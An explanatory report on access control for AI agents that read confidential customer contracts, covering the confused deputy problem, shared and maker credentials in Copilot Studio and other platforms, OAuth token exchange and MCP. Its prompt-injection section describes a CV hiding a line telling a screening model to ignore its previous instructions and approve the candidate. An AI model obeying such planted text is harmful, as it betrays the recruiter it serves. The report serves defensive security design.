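# Access control for AI agents that read confidential customer and contract data

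## The problem and the access-control ideas it rests on

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may open which information. Its rules developed around human users and programs that each did one fixed job. Companies now also connect AI agents to their customer databases, contract stores and shared files. In this report, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as search, database queries or email. An agent often has wider access than the employee who questions it, so its answer can disclose a record that the employee is not allowed to open.

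Suppose a firm has 10,000 customer contracts. Ana and Ben, who are account managers, may each read 200 of them, including 20 that both can read. Chen, in the legal department, may read all 10,000. The firm runs one agent for all three and gives it access to every contract so that it can answer Chen. While preparing a customer's renewal, Ana asks the agent what discounts the firm gives to customers of that size. The agent finds a close match among Ben's contracts and replies that the customer got 22% off for signing for three years. Ana isn't allowed to open that contract, but she has now learned a term the firm meant to keep from her, without breaking into anything or trying to trick anyone.

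Ana's case is invented, but similar cases have been reported. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, quotes Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security company Zenity, on "many cases" in which agents gave employees material information that they should not have had. Zenity sells software for policing agents, and Bargury gave no count, so his remark is evidence that such disclosures happen but is little help in judging how often.

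Some incidents look similar but have a different cause. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta acted on an agent's flawed advice and left company data open to unauthorised colleagues for over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data. The agent itself disclosed no records, so tighter limits on what it could read would not obviously have helped.

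### How an agent answers from company data

A model that was never trained on the company's contracts can quote them only if their text is in its context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes an answer. The text usually gets there through retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents and places the matching passages in the context. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes the process as a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats until it is done.

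For Ana's question, the loop might start with the model writing a search query about discounts for mid-sized customers. The software around the model sends that query to the contract store, along with the agent's credential (a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system). The store returns the best matches, the software adds them to the context, and the model writes its reply, which is all Ana sees. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that more of this process is hidden when the agent has more autonomy. They contrast a simple interface, which issues one query that the user could read, with a more independent agent, which picks its own sources and retrieves more than it shows the user.

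Commercial assistants work similarly. Microsoft says its 365 Copilot adds company content to the employee's prompt, sends the result to the model, and then runs security and privacy checks on the response. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* gives the example of ChatGPT assembling a briefing for a client call from Slack messages, emails, call notes and support tickets. Both companies say these products can access only what the user is already allowed to open. Ana's firm set no such limit. Its agent searched with its own credential, and the search ranked Ben's contract highly because the contract matched the question.

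### Identity, permission and least privilege

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish authentication from authorisation. Authenticating someone means verifying their identity, while authorising them means granting them access to certain information. For example, Ana's password verifies that she is Ana, but it doesn't determine whether she may read contract 4,117.

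In the disclosure above, both checks gave the right result for the agent's service account (an account that belongs to a piece of software and not to a person), but nothing checked Ana's identity or permissions. The store verified the service account, confirmed that it may open everything, and returned the passage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the organisation authorised, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

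The simplest way for a firm to record who may open a file or record is to attach an access control list, or ACL, that names the permitted people and groups. If the lists in Ana's firm name individuals, Ana appears on 200 of them and Chen on 10,000, all of which somebody has to edit when Chen leaves.

Role-based access control removes that chore. Administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles, so an employee can change jobs without anyone changing the permissions themselves (Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, 1995). If the role "legal" can read the whole store, replacing Chen takes one change of membership. Roles work badly for account managers, though. A single role for Ana and Ben would have to open every contract that either of them needs, which is 200 + 200 − 20 = 380 contracts, and each would gain access to 180 that belong to the other. The firm could create a separate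 role for each manager's customers, but it would then have about as many roles as managers and save very little work.

The intended rule is that an account manager may read a contract if the customer's record names that manager. Attribute-based access control works with rules of this form. *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC*, from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of a hospital where all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. Nobody has to list the individual nurses or patients. But the rule depends on accurate attributes, so if a customer record still names last year's account manager, that person can still read the contract.

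Whichever scheme a firm uses, it must decide how much access to grant. The classic answer is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. For an agent, that set depends on how the job is defined. If the job is to serve Ana, Ben and Chen, the agent needs access to all 10,000 contracts, and the firm's configuration satisfies the principle. If the job is to answer one question from Ana, the agent needs access to at most 200. Least privilege protects Ben's contracts only under the narrower definition, which requires the agent's access to change from one request to the next.

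Connecting an agent to many systems creates a further problem. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman observes that each of the agent's credentials may respect least privilege, while together they give it access that no ordinary service account was designed to have. Hartman is promoting a design for handling such credentials, but the observation does not depend on that design.

### The confused deputy

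Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority for a caller who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, in which he tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler write statistics on the use of programming language features to a file in SYSX. Ordinary users had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", to write files in its own directory.

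The company's billing file was in SYSX too. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license and allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the license from the staff, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

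The parts of the story carry over to Ana's firm almost one for one.

| At Tymshare | At Ana's firm |
|---|---|
| The user who runs the compiler | Ana, the requester (the employee who gives the agent a question or task) |
| The compiler | The agent |
| The file name that the user supplies | Ana's question about discounts |
| The home files license | The service account that opens all 10,000 contracts |
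| The statistics file, the reason for the license | Chen's questions, the reason for the wide access |
| The operating system, which checks the license | The contract store, which checks the service account |
| The billing file | The contract with Ben's customer |
| The lost billing information | The 22% discount in Ana's answer |

Hardy remarks that the code for the debugging output was correct when the staff wrote it and became wrong when they added the license. Similarly, Ana's agent could disclose only what Chen was allowed to read while Chen was its only user. It became unsafe when the firm opened it to account managers, which required no change to its code.

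The differences between the two cases mostly make the agent's worse. Hardy's user had to know the name of the billing file, whereas retrieval found Ben's contract for Ana without her knowing it existed. With an agent, an honest question is enough to cause the problem, though recent descriptions tend to assume an attacker. Hartman writes of an entity that "coerces" a more privileged one, and HashiCorp's *Before you build agentic AI, understand the confused deputy problem* describes a user or program that "tricks" it. HashiCorp adds that when agents call other agents, the calls often run on the agents' own permissions instead of those of the person who asked.

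Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and open a file explicitly on the user's authority, so the request for the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to a particular object. With capabilities, the user hands over a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name. If Ana's question came with tickets for her 200 contracts, and the agent could open nothing else while working on it, the agent could not open Ben's contract, however well it matched the question.

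### Prompt injection

Unlike a compiler, which runs fixed code, a language model can change what it does in response to any text in its context, including the documents it retrieves. Prompt injection is text in a document or message that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

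Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart. David C explains that a language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

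Ana's disclosure involved no injection, but the idea still applies to the easiest fix, which would be to add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it never to reveal contracts that the requester isn't allowed to open. That sentence would sit in the same context as Ana's question and Ben's contract, and nothing would guarantee that it overrides either. David C advises designers to rely on ordinary, deterministic software that constrains what the system can do.

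### Why customer and contract data are hard to protect

A single contract contains both harmless and secret terms. The support team may need the renewal date and the delivery address, but not the discount or the cap on liability. Access control usually applies to whole objects. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the contents of a protected object to diamonds in a vault, because anyone with the combination can take any of them. A firm that stores each contract as one file must therefore give the support team access to the whole contract or none of it. Lahjouji and Colaco add that files, unlike databases, usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

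Permission also depends on who serves which customer, and that changes. The 1975 tutorial gives a similar example of an airline whose boarding staff may print passenger lists only for the flights they are responsible for. Customer relationships last longer than flights and pass from one account manager to another, sometimes in the middle of a negotiation. Saltzer and Schroeder require a system to check every access to every object, and they are wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If a customer moves from Ana to Ben at noon, an agent that still relies on the morning's permissions will wrongly allow Ana access and deny it to Ben.

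Firms often promise customers that they will keep contract terms confidential, and such a promise may restrict who inside the firm can see them. The firm is then not free to decide that Ana's curiosity is harmless. It also can't undo the disclosure, because once Ana has seen the 22%, she will have it in mind at her next negotiation. OpenAI's guide notes that, for an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval before a message goes out does not undo the sensitive read or close off other routes to disclosure.

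### Where disclosure can arise

Confidential data can leak at four places in such a system, and fixing one may leave the others open. In Ana's case, the leak arose from the agent's credentials, because its service account had access to 10,000 contracts, 9,800 of which she may not read. The same fault can occur when an agent runs on the credentials of the employee who built it and shared it with colleagues.

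If the firm fixes this by letting the agent open only what Ana can, the agent's answers are still only as safe as the permissions in the source system. If somebody once shared a folder of Ben's contracts with the whole company, Ana could always have opened it but probably never came across it. Oversharing means setting permissions that let more employees open a file than its owner intended. Bargury argues that it matters more now because companies had relied on the effort of searching to deter nosy employees, and that effort doesn't limit an agent.

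The data an agent may use also depends on its readers, meaning everyone who will see its output, whether or not they asked for it. An answer for Ana alone may draw on all 200 contracts she can open. If the agent posts the answer in a channel that Ben also follows, it may draw only on the 20 contracts that both can open, because using any of the other 180 could disclose their contents to Ben. Adding Chen to the channel doesn't change this limit, since Chen may read all 200.

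The remaining problem is what the model does with a record after an authorized read. Suppose Chen asks the agent to compare liability caps across the store, and the agent saves a note of its findings in its memory. A week later Ben asks about liability, and the note is included in the agent's context. The contract store performs no check because nobody has opened a contract this time. Lahjouji and Colaco list this among the risks of agents that keep memory between sessions. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that dealt with a related problem by labelling every output file with the highest classification among its inputs. The agent's note has no such label unless somebody builds the software to attach one.

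## Agents that run on a shared account or their maker's credentials

Ana's agent may have wide access because an administrator gave it a service account, or because an employee with wide access built it and left it signed in under their own name. An employee can do this without an administrator, so a firm may not know that it has such agents.

Suppose Chen is tired of answering account managers' questions about contract wording, so he builds an agent to answer them and shares it with the sales department. An employee who builds an agent and shares it with colleagues is its maker. Ana then asks Chen's agent her question about discounts.

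### One request, step by step

1. While building the agent, Chen adds the contract store as a tool and signs in to it once. The agent platform keeps that connection for later use.
2. Ana opens the agent in the company's chat program. The platform authenticates her and confirms that Chen shared the agent with her department.
3. Ana types her question, and the model writes a search query.
4. The platform sends the query to the contract store over Chen's connection. The request contains the query and Chen's credential, but not Ana's name.
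5. The store authenticates Chen, confirms that Chen may read all 10,000 contracts, and returns the passage about the 22% discount.
6. The model writes its answer, and Ana reads it.

The platform checked whether Ana may use the agent, but again nothing checked whether she may read the contract. The platform had her identity at step 2 but left it out at step 4, the step that token-exchange designs try to fix.

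With a service account, an administrator sets up the connection in step 1 and the store checks that account in step 5. Everything else stays the same, including what Ana learns. A service account's access changes when an administrator changes it, while a connection that uses Chen's credentials gains or loses access whenever Chen does. If Chen joins the team negotiating an acquisition and gets access to its contracts, the sales department can query those contracts the same day, without any change to the agent. The store also records Chen as the person who read the contract with Ben's customer, so anyone investigating the disclosure would start with the wrong employee.

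### How many companies run agents this way

The most direct figures come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, sponsored it. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 43% of organisations had agents using a shared or generic service account and 31% had agents operating under a human user's identity. The 228 respondents, surveyed in January 2026, were all IT and security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).

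These are shares of organisations, so a company with one such agent counts the same as a company with 500. The two figures can't be added, because respondents could give several answers (the shares for this question total 174%). "A human user's identity" could also mean the maker's or the requester's. If Ana's agent had run under her identity, it could not have opened the contract, yet her firm would still count towards the same 31%.

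Another 36% said they give agents a dedicated identity, but that doesn't by itself limit what an agent can read. The service account in Ana's firm could belong to that one agent and still open 10,000 contracts. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, though this is an opinion and most of them agreed only "somewhat". The survey is fair evidence that shared accounts are common, but it doesn't estimate how often an employee has learned something through one.

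### Maker credentials in Copilot Studio

Microsoft Copilot Studio lets people build agents with little or no programming. A maker who adds a tool that needs a login can choose either end-user credentials, where each person who uses the agent signs in to the connected system themselves, or maker-provided credentials, where the agent uses the maker's login for everybody.

Microsoft warns that running an agent on its maker's credentials "could lead to oversharing of data or capabilities", because a user might retrieve information that only the maker's account is allowed to open. This is a looser sense of "oversharing" than usual, since Ana will still see the discount even if the permissions in the contract store are exactly what its owner intended.

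A tutorial on the feature by Pentyala (2025) shows the notice that makers see when they publish an agent, which warns that anyone they share it with "can use the original author's credentials". The notice is clear, but it goes to the maker and not to Ben, whose customer's terms could be exposed. The maker wants the agent to work and may have little idea which contracts each colleague is allowed to read.

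A Microsoft post lists maker authentication among ten common misconfigurations that the company's security staff observe in practice. It illustrates them with a help desk agent that a support team member builds and connects to a company database to look up customer information. The maker decides not to require users to sign in because the agent is only for internal use. Microsoft says security teams rarely get any signal when an employee creates an agent like this.

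### Which setting is the default

Sources disagree about which credentials a tool uses by default. In the same security post, Microsoft says that tools default to end-user credentials and that switching to the maker's triggers a warning. *Inside Copilot Studio*, by the security company BeyondTrust, draws on months of reverse-engineering and reports that the product "often selects" maker-provided credentials. BeyondTrust's Simon Maxwell-Stewart goes further in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, saying that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials.

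The default seems to depend on the tool. Microsoft's post says maker authentication is the default for "certain tools", which seems inconsistent with its general statement a paragraph later. Pluto Security, another security company, says one of these is the computer-use tool, which lets an agent operate websites and applications as a person would.

The default may also have changed over time. Duffy (2026), in *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes an agent that offered the option to publish with the maker's credentials until a few weeks earlier. By January it was asking every colleague to sign in. This is one user's recollection, but such a change would explain why careful people report different defaults for the same product.

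Copilot Studio allows both end-user and maker-provided credentials unless an administrator intervenes. This default is undisputed, and it matters more to administrators than a tool's initial setting, because a maker can change a tool that starts on the safer end-user credentials. One blogger at It Ain't Boring did so after several failed attempts to get a tool working with end-user credentials. With maker-provided credentials, "it just worked". Many makers will presumably switch for the same reason, without having any view on access control.

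### The administrator's control

Administrators can remove the choice by allowing only end-user credentials in the settings for an environment (a container that holds a set of agents and their data). According to Microsoft, this switches all tools of all agents in that environment at once, including agents already in use. The next time Ana starts a conversation, the agent prompts her to sign in to the contract store. The store checks her permissions at step 5 and does not return the contract with Ben's customer. The setting also covers automated workflows that the agent calls as tools, and it blocks stored secrets such as API keys, which would otherwise be an easy way around it.

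Microsoft (2025) presented enforced end-user authentication as a preview feature in May 2025. A notice reproduced in Handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* gave September 19, 2025 as the start of general availability. Later notices, which itelio reposted, moved the date to October 30, 2025 and then to August 25, 2026. All three notices describe the restriction as off by default, so a firm that has never changed the setting still allows maker credentials.

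Microsoft has also announced a narrower measure, which stops makers from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials or other identities "not intended for reuse". It fits the problem more closely, because an agent running on Chen's credentials does no harm while Chen is its only user. itelio gives July 24, 2026 as the start of the public preview, and Microsoft planned general availability for September.

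### The case for shared credentials

If shared credentials were merely careless, every firm should block them today. But some agents have a good reason to use them.

Duffy's colleagues had no accounts in ServiceNow, the system the agent was reading, and were not going to get any. Duffy had read-only access and thought that was enough for the tool's purpose. Asking the colleagues to sign in made the agent useless to them, and after eight days Duffy found the setting for maker-provided credentials and switched it back. In a similar case in Pentyala's tutorial, people register through an agent that writes the record to a database they can't open.

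In Pentyala's case, the user contributes a record and gets back only its identifier, so the agent discloses little. Duffy's agent returns data, so its safety depends on whether the colleagues are entitled to everything the connection can read. Read-only access prevents the agent from altering records, but it doesn't protect against a case like Ana's, which only required reading one.

An older version of Microsoft's *Configuring end user authentication* recommends the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as finding the support team's phone number for a given zip code. Everyone who can use that agent is allowed to know the number, so it doesn't matter whose login fetches it. A maker could test any tool by asking whether they would email everything it can reach to everyone who can use the agent. Chen's tool fails this test because Chen would not email 10,000 contracts to the sales department.

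### When nobody is there to sign in

Other agents run without a user's request. Suppose Ana's firm wants an agent that runs at six every morning, when nobody is there to type a password. It finds the contracts that expire within 90 days and reminds each account manager.

Copilot Studio starts such agents with event triggers, which respond to a new file, a changed database row or the passing of time. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, these triggers can use only the maker's credentials, and an agent that runs unattended must also use them for every action that needs a login. Microsoft adds that people who can also chat with such an agent may be able to reach data through the maker's login. An agent that Chen built to send reminders could therefore also answer Ana's question about discounts.

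Microsoft warns that once an environment blocks maker credentials, agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail, because each tool call then needs a live user. Blocking maker credentials everywhere would close Ana's route to the contract, but it would also stop the morning reminders. Because the control works per environment, a firm can block maker credentials in the environment for agents that employees chat with. It can put the few agents that must run without a user in another environment and restrict who can build and share them.

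Microsoft has begun to offer a way around the dilemma. A notice reposted by itelio announces triggers that run on end-user credentials, in public preview from July 30, 2026, so that an agent can work in the background on behalf of each person it is shared with. This suits work that can be divided by employee. The reminder agent could run once for Ana over her 200 contracts and once for Ben over his. It would need lasting authorisation from each of them, and Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, warns that scheduled agents relying on a person's token can fail silently when the token expires. Running as Ana would not work for a monthly report on liability caps across all 10,000 contracts, because the report needs access that she doesn't have.

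### Fixed users in ServiceNow and Salesforce

Other platforms offer the same two arrangements under different names. In ServiceNow, an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever invoked it, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. The alternative is an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. ServiceNow's *Build your agent* recommends an AI user only when the agent needs more access than its users have. That restriction is sensible, but giving an agent more access than its users also creates the conditions for a confused deputy.

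ServiceNow lets administrators restrict a dynamic user further through role masking, which gives the agent only those of the requester's roles that are on a permitted list. If Chen has roles for legal and personnel files, and the list contains only the legal role, the agent can't open personnel files even when acting for Chen. Role masking doesn't apply to an AI user, where the main protection is an access control list on the agent itself. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* stresses that this list controls who may invoke the agent but doesn't restrict what the agent does afterwards.

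According to the same page, ServiceNow checks Ana's roles when she starts a workflow that calls several agents. If the workflow runs as an AI user, ServiceNow checks the AI user's roles instead of Ana's when the workflow calls an agent. An administrator could bar Ana from an agent that reads contracts, and she could still get its output through a workflow she is allowed to start.

Salesforce, whose main product is a customer database, logs its employee agents in as the person they are helping and says the agents follow that person's permissions. For agents that need their own account, the command described in Salesforce's *org create agent-user* creates a user with its own profile and permission sets. The customer decides how much that user can see. In *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents*, Salesforce tells administrators that configuring agents securely is their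 part of a shared responsibility.

### Narrowing an unattended agent

An agent that must run alone should at least have an account that no person uses. Glean offers such an account, and an administrator sets its maximum access in advance. In Glean's example, this keeps the agent from inheriting all of an executive's access. The audit log lists the agent as the author of each action and separately records the person or schedule that started it. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, likewise has a "delegate" mode, in which the user's permissions limit the agent, and a separate "ambient" mode for scheduled work.

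New Copilot Studio agents also now automatically receive an identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, according to Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*, which reports on a July 2026 update to Microsoft's documentation. For agents that read Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, administrators can create an agent user and assign it security roles, though Microsoft still labels this feature a preview. An identity makes an agent visible in the directory, but administrators still have to choose narrow roles for it.

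An agent with a fixed account is safe only if every user may already open every record the account can open, so the account can generally cover less data as more people use the agent. If the users are Chen and equally cleared colleagues in the legal department, the account can cover all 10,000 contracts. If they are Ana and Ben, it can cover only the 20 that both may read, and adding a third account manager who may read none of those 20 reduces the number to zero.

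Platforms can partly enforce the limit on users. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio lets administrators cap how many people a maker can share an agent with. A cap of 20 would keep Chen's agent from reaching the whole company, but Ana could easily be one of the 20, so somebody also has to check the names.

The morning reminders don't require the full contracts. The firm could give the agent's account a list of only each customer's name, renewal date and account manager, and have ordinary software address the emails. If the model made a mistake, Ana might learn when one of Ben's customers' contracts expires, but the agent would have no discount to reveal. The firm should also keep this agent out of the chat program and let Ana question a separate agent that has no stored login.

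## Carrying the employee's identity through to the data

An agent without a stored login needs another way to open contracts for Ana. If she gave it her password, it could use every system she can until she changed the password. The usual alternative is delegation, in which one party gives another a limited part of its authority, with a record of who acts for whom. Ana gives the agent permission to read her contracts for a few minutes, and each request to the contract store identifies both of them.

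Companies can build this on OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework that lets a person give an application limited access to a service without sharing their password. An authorisation server authenticates people and programs and issues tokens, which are pieces of data that work as credentials. The application sends a token with each request, and the service uses it to decide whether to answer.

### From sign-in to search result

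Suppose the firm's chat program, agent and contract store all rely on the same authorisation server. Ana's question about discounts then goes through seven steps.

1. Ana signs in. The authorisation server gives the chat program a token that identifies her and works only with the agent.
2. Ana types her question, and the chat program sends it to the agent along with her token.
3. The model writes a search query. Before sending it, the software around the model asks the authorisation server to exchange Ana's token for a new one. This request contains Ana's token, the agent's own credential and the name of the contract store.
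4. The authorisation server checks both credentials and decides whether this agent may act for Ana at the contract store. If so, it issues a token that names both of them and expires after a few minutes.
5. The software sends the query and the new token to the contract store.
6. The store checks the token, looks up what Ana and the agent may each read, and returns passages only from contracts that both may read.
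7. The model writes its answer from those passages.

Ana's name now reaches the store with the query, unlike in the setup with Chen's login. The contract with Ben's customer never enters the model's context, so the model can't disclose the 22% discount even if it makes a mistake or somebody manipulates it.

The exchange in steps 3 and 4 follows *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, published in January 2020. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* calls Ana's token the subject token and the agent's credential the actor token. Ana's token may also contain a "may_act" field that lists who is allowed to act for her, and the authorisation server can check the agent against it. The paper warns that without authentication of the program requesting the exchange, anyone who stole Ana's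 token could trade it for tokens to other systems.

The software around the model should handle all of this, because text in a retrieved document could cause the model to reveal a token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), therefore forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials.

### What the token contains

The new token is a short list of named fields. Ana's might look like this:

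| Field | Value in Ana's token | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The firm's authorisation server | Who issued the token |
| sub (subject) | Ana | Whose authority the agent is using |
| act (actor) | The renewals agent | Who is making the request |
| aud (audience) | The contract store | Where the token works |
| scope | Read contracts | What kind of access it allows |
| exp (expiry) | Five minutes after issue | When it stops working |

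The authorisation server normally signs the token, so nobody can change "Ana" to "Chen" without invalidating the signature. A thief could still use the token unchanged, because the common kind works for whoever holds it, which is why its lifetime is short. One token in the standard's examples expires after a minute.

The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Ana and the store has no way to distinguish the agent from her. Impersonation would be enough to keep Ben's contract from Ana, but the store could not give the agent narrower access than Ana has, and its log would show Ana opening dozens of contracts within a few seconds. The authorisation server controls which kind of token it issues, so a firm that wants both names in the token has to configure the server to include them.

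Specifications differ on which field should name the agent. The standard uses "act". Kasselman and colleagues use "client_id", which identifies the application that requested the token. In another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications don't represent the acting party consistently, so companies fall back on private conventions. In McGuinness's scheme, "client_id" identifies the registered application and "act" identifies whoever is using the authority. If a firm registers its agent platform once and then runs 50 agents on it, all 50 could share one "client_id", which wouldn't show which agent was acting. A contract store that looks for the agent in one field will also miss it if the authorisation server uses the other.

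### What the contract store still has to do

A token carries Ana's identity to the store but doesn't enforce anything. If the store checks only the scope, "read contracts", it will still return Ben's contract. The standard lets each service define what its scopes mean, but Kasselman and colleagues require the system that holds the data to use both the user's and the agent's identifiers to decide on access.

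The data store also needs permissions it can look up for each employee. In the ServiceNow case where a maker's colleagues had no accounts in the system, their names in a token would have matched nothing, so someone would first have had to decide what each colleague could read.

When the token contains only Ana's name, the store can apply the permissions in force at the time of each request. The authorisation server could instead write her 200 contract numbers into the token, which would spare the store the lookup. But if a customer were then reassigned from Ana to Ben, her token would still give access to that customer's contract until the token expired.

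Cancelling access takes more work than granting it. Under the standard, exchanging Ana's token for the agent's creates no lasting link between them, so cancelling hers doesn't automatically cancel the agent's, though a firm can build that link itself. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent's task might not invalidate a token that another service already holds, so security staff need to stop the work and revoke the access separately. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires systems that receive a revocation notice to stop relying on the affected tokens and on any earlier decisions they have stored.

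### The intersection of requester, agent and task

Ana's firm may not want its agent to read everything that the most senior requester can. Suppose it cuts the agent's own access from all 10,000 contracts to the 6,000 with current customers, which include Ana's 200. On Monday Ana asks the agent to prepare 15 of her renewals. Three limits now apply, and the safe rule is that the agent may read a contract only if all three allow it:

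readable contracts = (what the requester may read) ∩ (what the agent may read) ∩ (what the task covers)

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the items that two sets have in common. The agent's 6,000 contracts include all 200 that Ana may read, so the first two limits leave 200. The task covers 15 of those. During this task, the agent can read only those 15, not the other 185 that Ana may read or the 5,800 that she may not.

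Other requests give different results:

| Request | Requester | Agent | Task | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prepares her renewals | 200 | 6,000 | 15 of hers | 15 |
| Ana asks about discounts, with no task limit | 200 | 6,000 | No limit | 200 |
| Chen compares liability caps, with no task limit | 10,000 | 6,000 | No limit | 6,000 |
| Ana's task list wrongly includes three contracts that only Ben may read | 200 | 6,000 | 18 | 15 |

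The requester's limit prevents the original disclosure. Without it, the agent could open all 18 contracts in the last row, including Ben's three (if they are among the 6,000). The agent's limit matters most for people like Chen. If the agent retrieves a document containing a prompt injection while working for Chen, it can reach 6,000 contracts but not the remaining 4,000, which might include those for a confidential acquisition. The task limit similarly restricts the agent when it works for Ana. Without that limit, a manipulated or confused agent could bring any of her 200 contracts into a document about 15.

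The task limit also reduces the agent's usefulness the most. If Ana asks halfway through her renewals what discounts her other customers get, the agent can't look at the other 185 contracts, even though she is allowed to open them all herself. OpenAI recommends that when legitimate work outgrows its original scope, an agent pause and request a new decision rather than silently widen its access. A firm that sets very tight task limits will therefore interrupt its employees often, and they may look for a less restricted tool.

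Kasselman and colleagues say that widening access should take more than a click on "yes" in the chat window. They want the authorisation server to make the decision, for example by sending a request to the employee's phone, so that the approval produces a new grant that other systems can verify. But they concede that the existing protocol for such requests doesn't fit mid-task approvals very well.

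### Who decides what the task covers

The firm already has records of what Ana and the agent may read, but somebody has to work out which contracts the task "prepare my renewals" covers. Kasselman and colleagues call such a task a mission and note that people usually express it in ordinary language. They expect a planning step to turn it into specific access requests, but they leave the method out of their draft.

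OpenAI's guide suggests that the system create a task token when an employee gives an agent work. The system ties the token to that employee and to the running copy of the agent, and can record the permitted purpose and scope in it. The agent later exchanges the token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. The firm can therefore refuse access before the agent contacts the contract store.

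The guide doesn't explain how to choose the 15 contracts. If the model chooses them, the task limit is only as reliable as the model, though Ana's own limit of 200 still holds. For a predictable task, ordinary software can choose more reliably. It could search the customer database for contracts that name Ana and expire this quarter, then store the 15 contract numbers under a task identifier that the contract store looks up. An open-ended request such as "find anything useful for my meeting" can't be turned into a query like this, so the firm may have to rely mainly on the other two limits.

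An agent can also get too much access by requesting one token for several services. Suppose it needs to read contracts and write emails, and it requests a single token for both services with the scopes "read" and "write". Under the exchange standard, that request applies both scopes to both services, so the agent has also asked for permission to read Ana's email and change her contracts. It should request one token to read contracts and another to write emails.

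### The tool between the agent and the store

Agents often reach company data through another program, such as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open specification for connecting agents to tools. The server offers a tool such as contract search, and an MCP client in the agent's software calls it. Ana's query then makes two hops, from the agent to the MCP server and from there to the contract store.

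The Model Context Protocol (2026), in the version dated July 28, sets rules for the first hop, from client to MCP server. The client must name the MCP server for which it wants a token, and that server must verify that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for it. Naming the server helps only if the authorisation server supports the feature. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), already required each MCP server to publish the location of its authorisation server so that clients know where to get a token.

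On the second hop, the MCP server must not simply pass Ana's token on to the store, as Zuplo, which sells software for managing connections between programs, explains in its MCP glossary. Forwarding would work only if the server and the store both accepted the same token, and anyone who stole it from the server could query the store directly. Kasselman and colleagues also advise against tools forwarding tokens, because the practice makes theft more likely and helps an attacker move from one system to the next.

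The MCP server could exchange Ana's token for one that works at the contract store, which keeps her identity. It could also log in to the store with its own service account, which obeys the ban on forwarding her token but brings back the confused deputy problem. In May, tianpan.co's blog post *OAuth in MCP* (2026) argued that MCP left this choice to whoever builds the server, and that "every enterprise integration is currently improvising" at this step. The post predates the July version of MCP. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, also from July, suggests token exchange for this hop.

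Some companies forward the token anyway. Apollo acknowledged in its MCP server documentation (*Limitations*, copy from February 2026) that the server passes users' tokens straight to the systems behind it and that this may conflict with the MCP specification. Apollo explained that many company systems need the user's identity to apply their existing access rules. If the alternative is a service account with wide access, forwarding may well protect Ben's contract better, even though it breaks the rule. Token exchange avoids that trade-off, but the firm needs an authorisation server that supports it and a contract store that accepts the new tokens.

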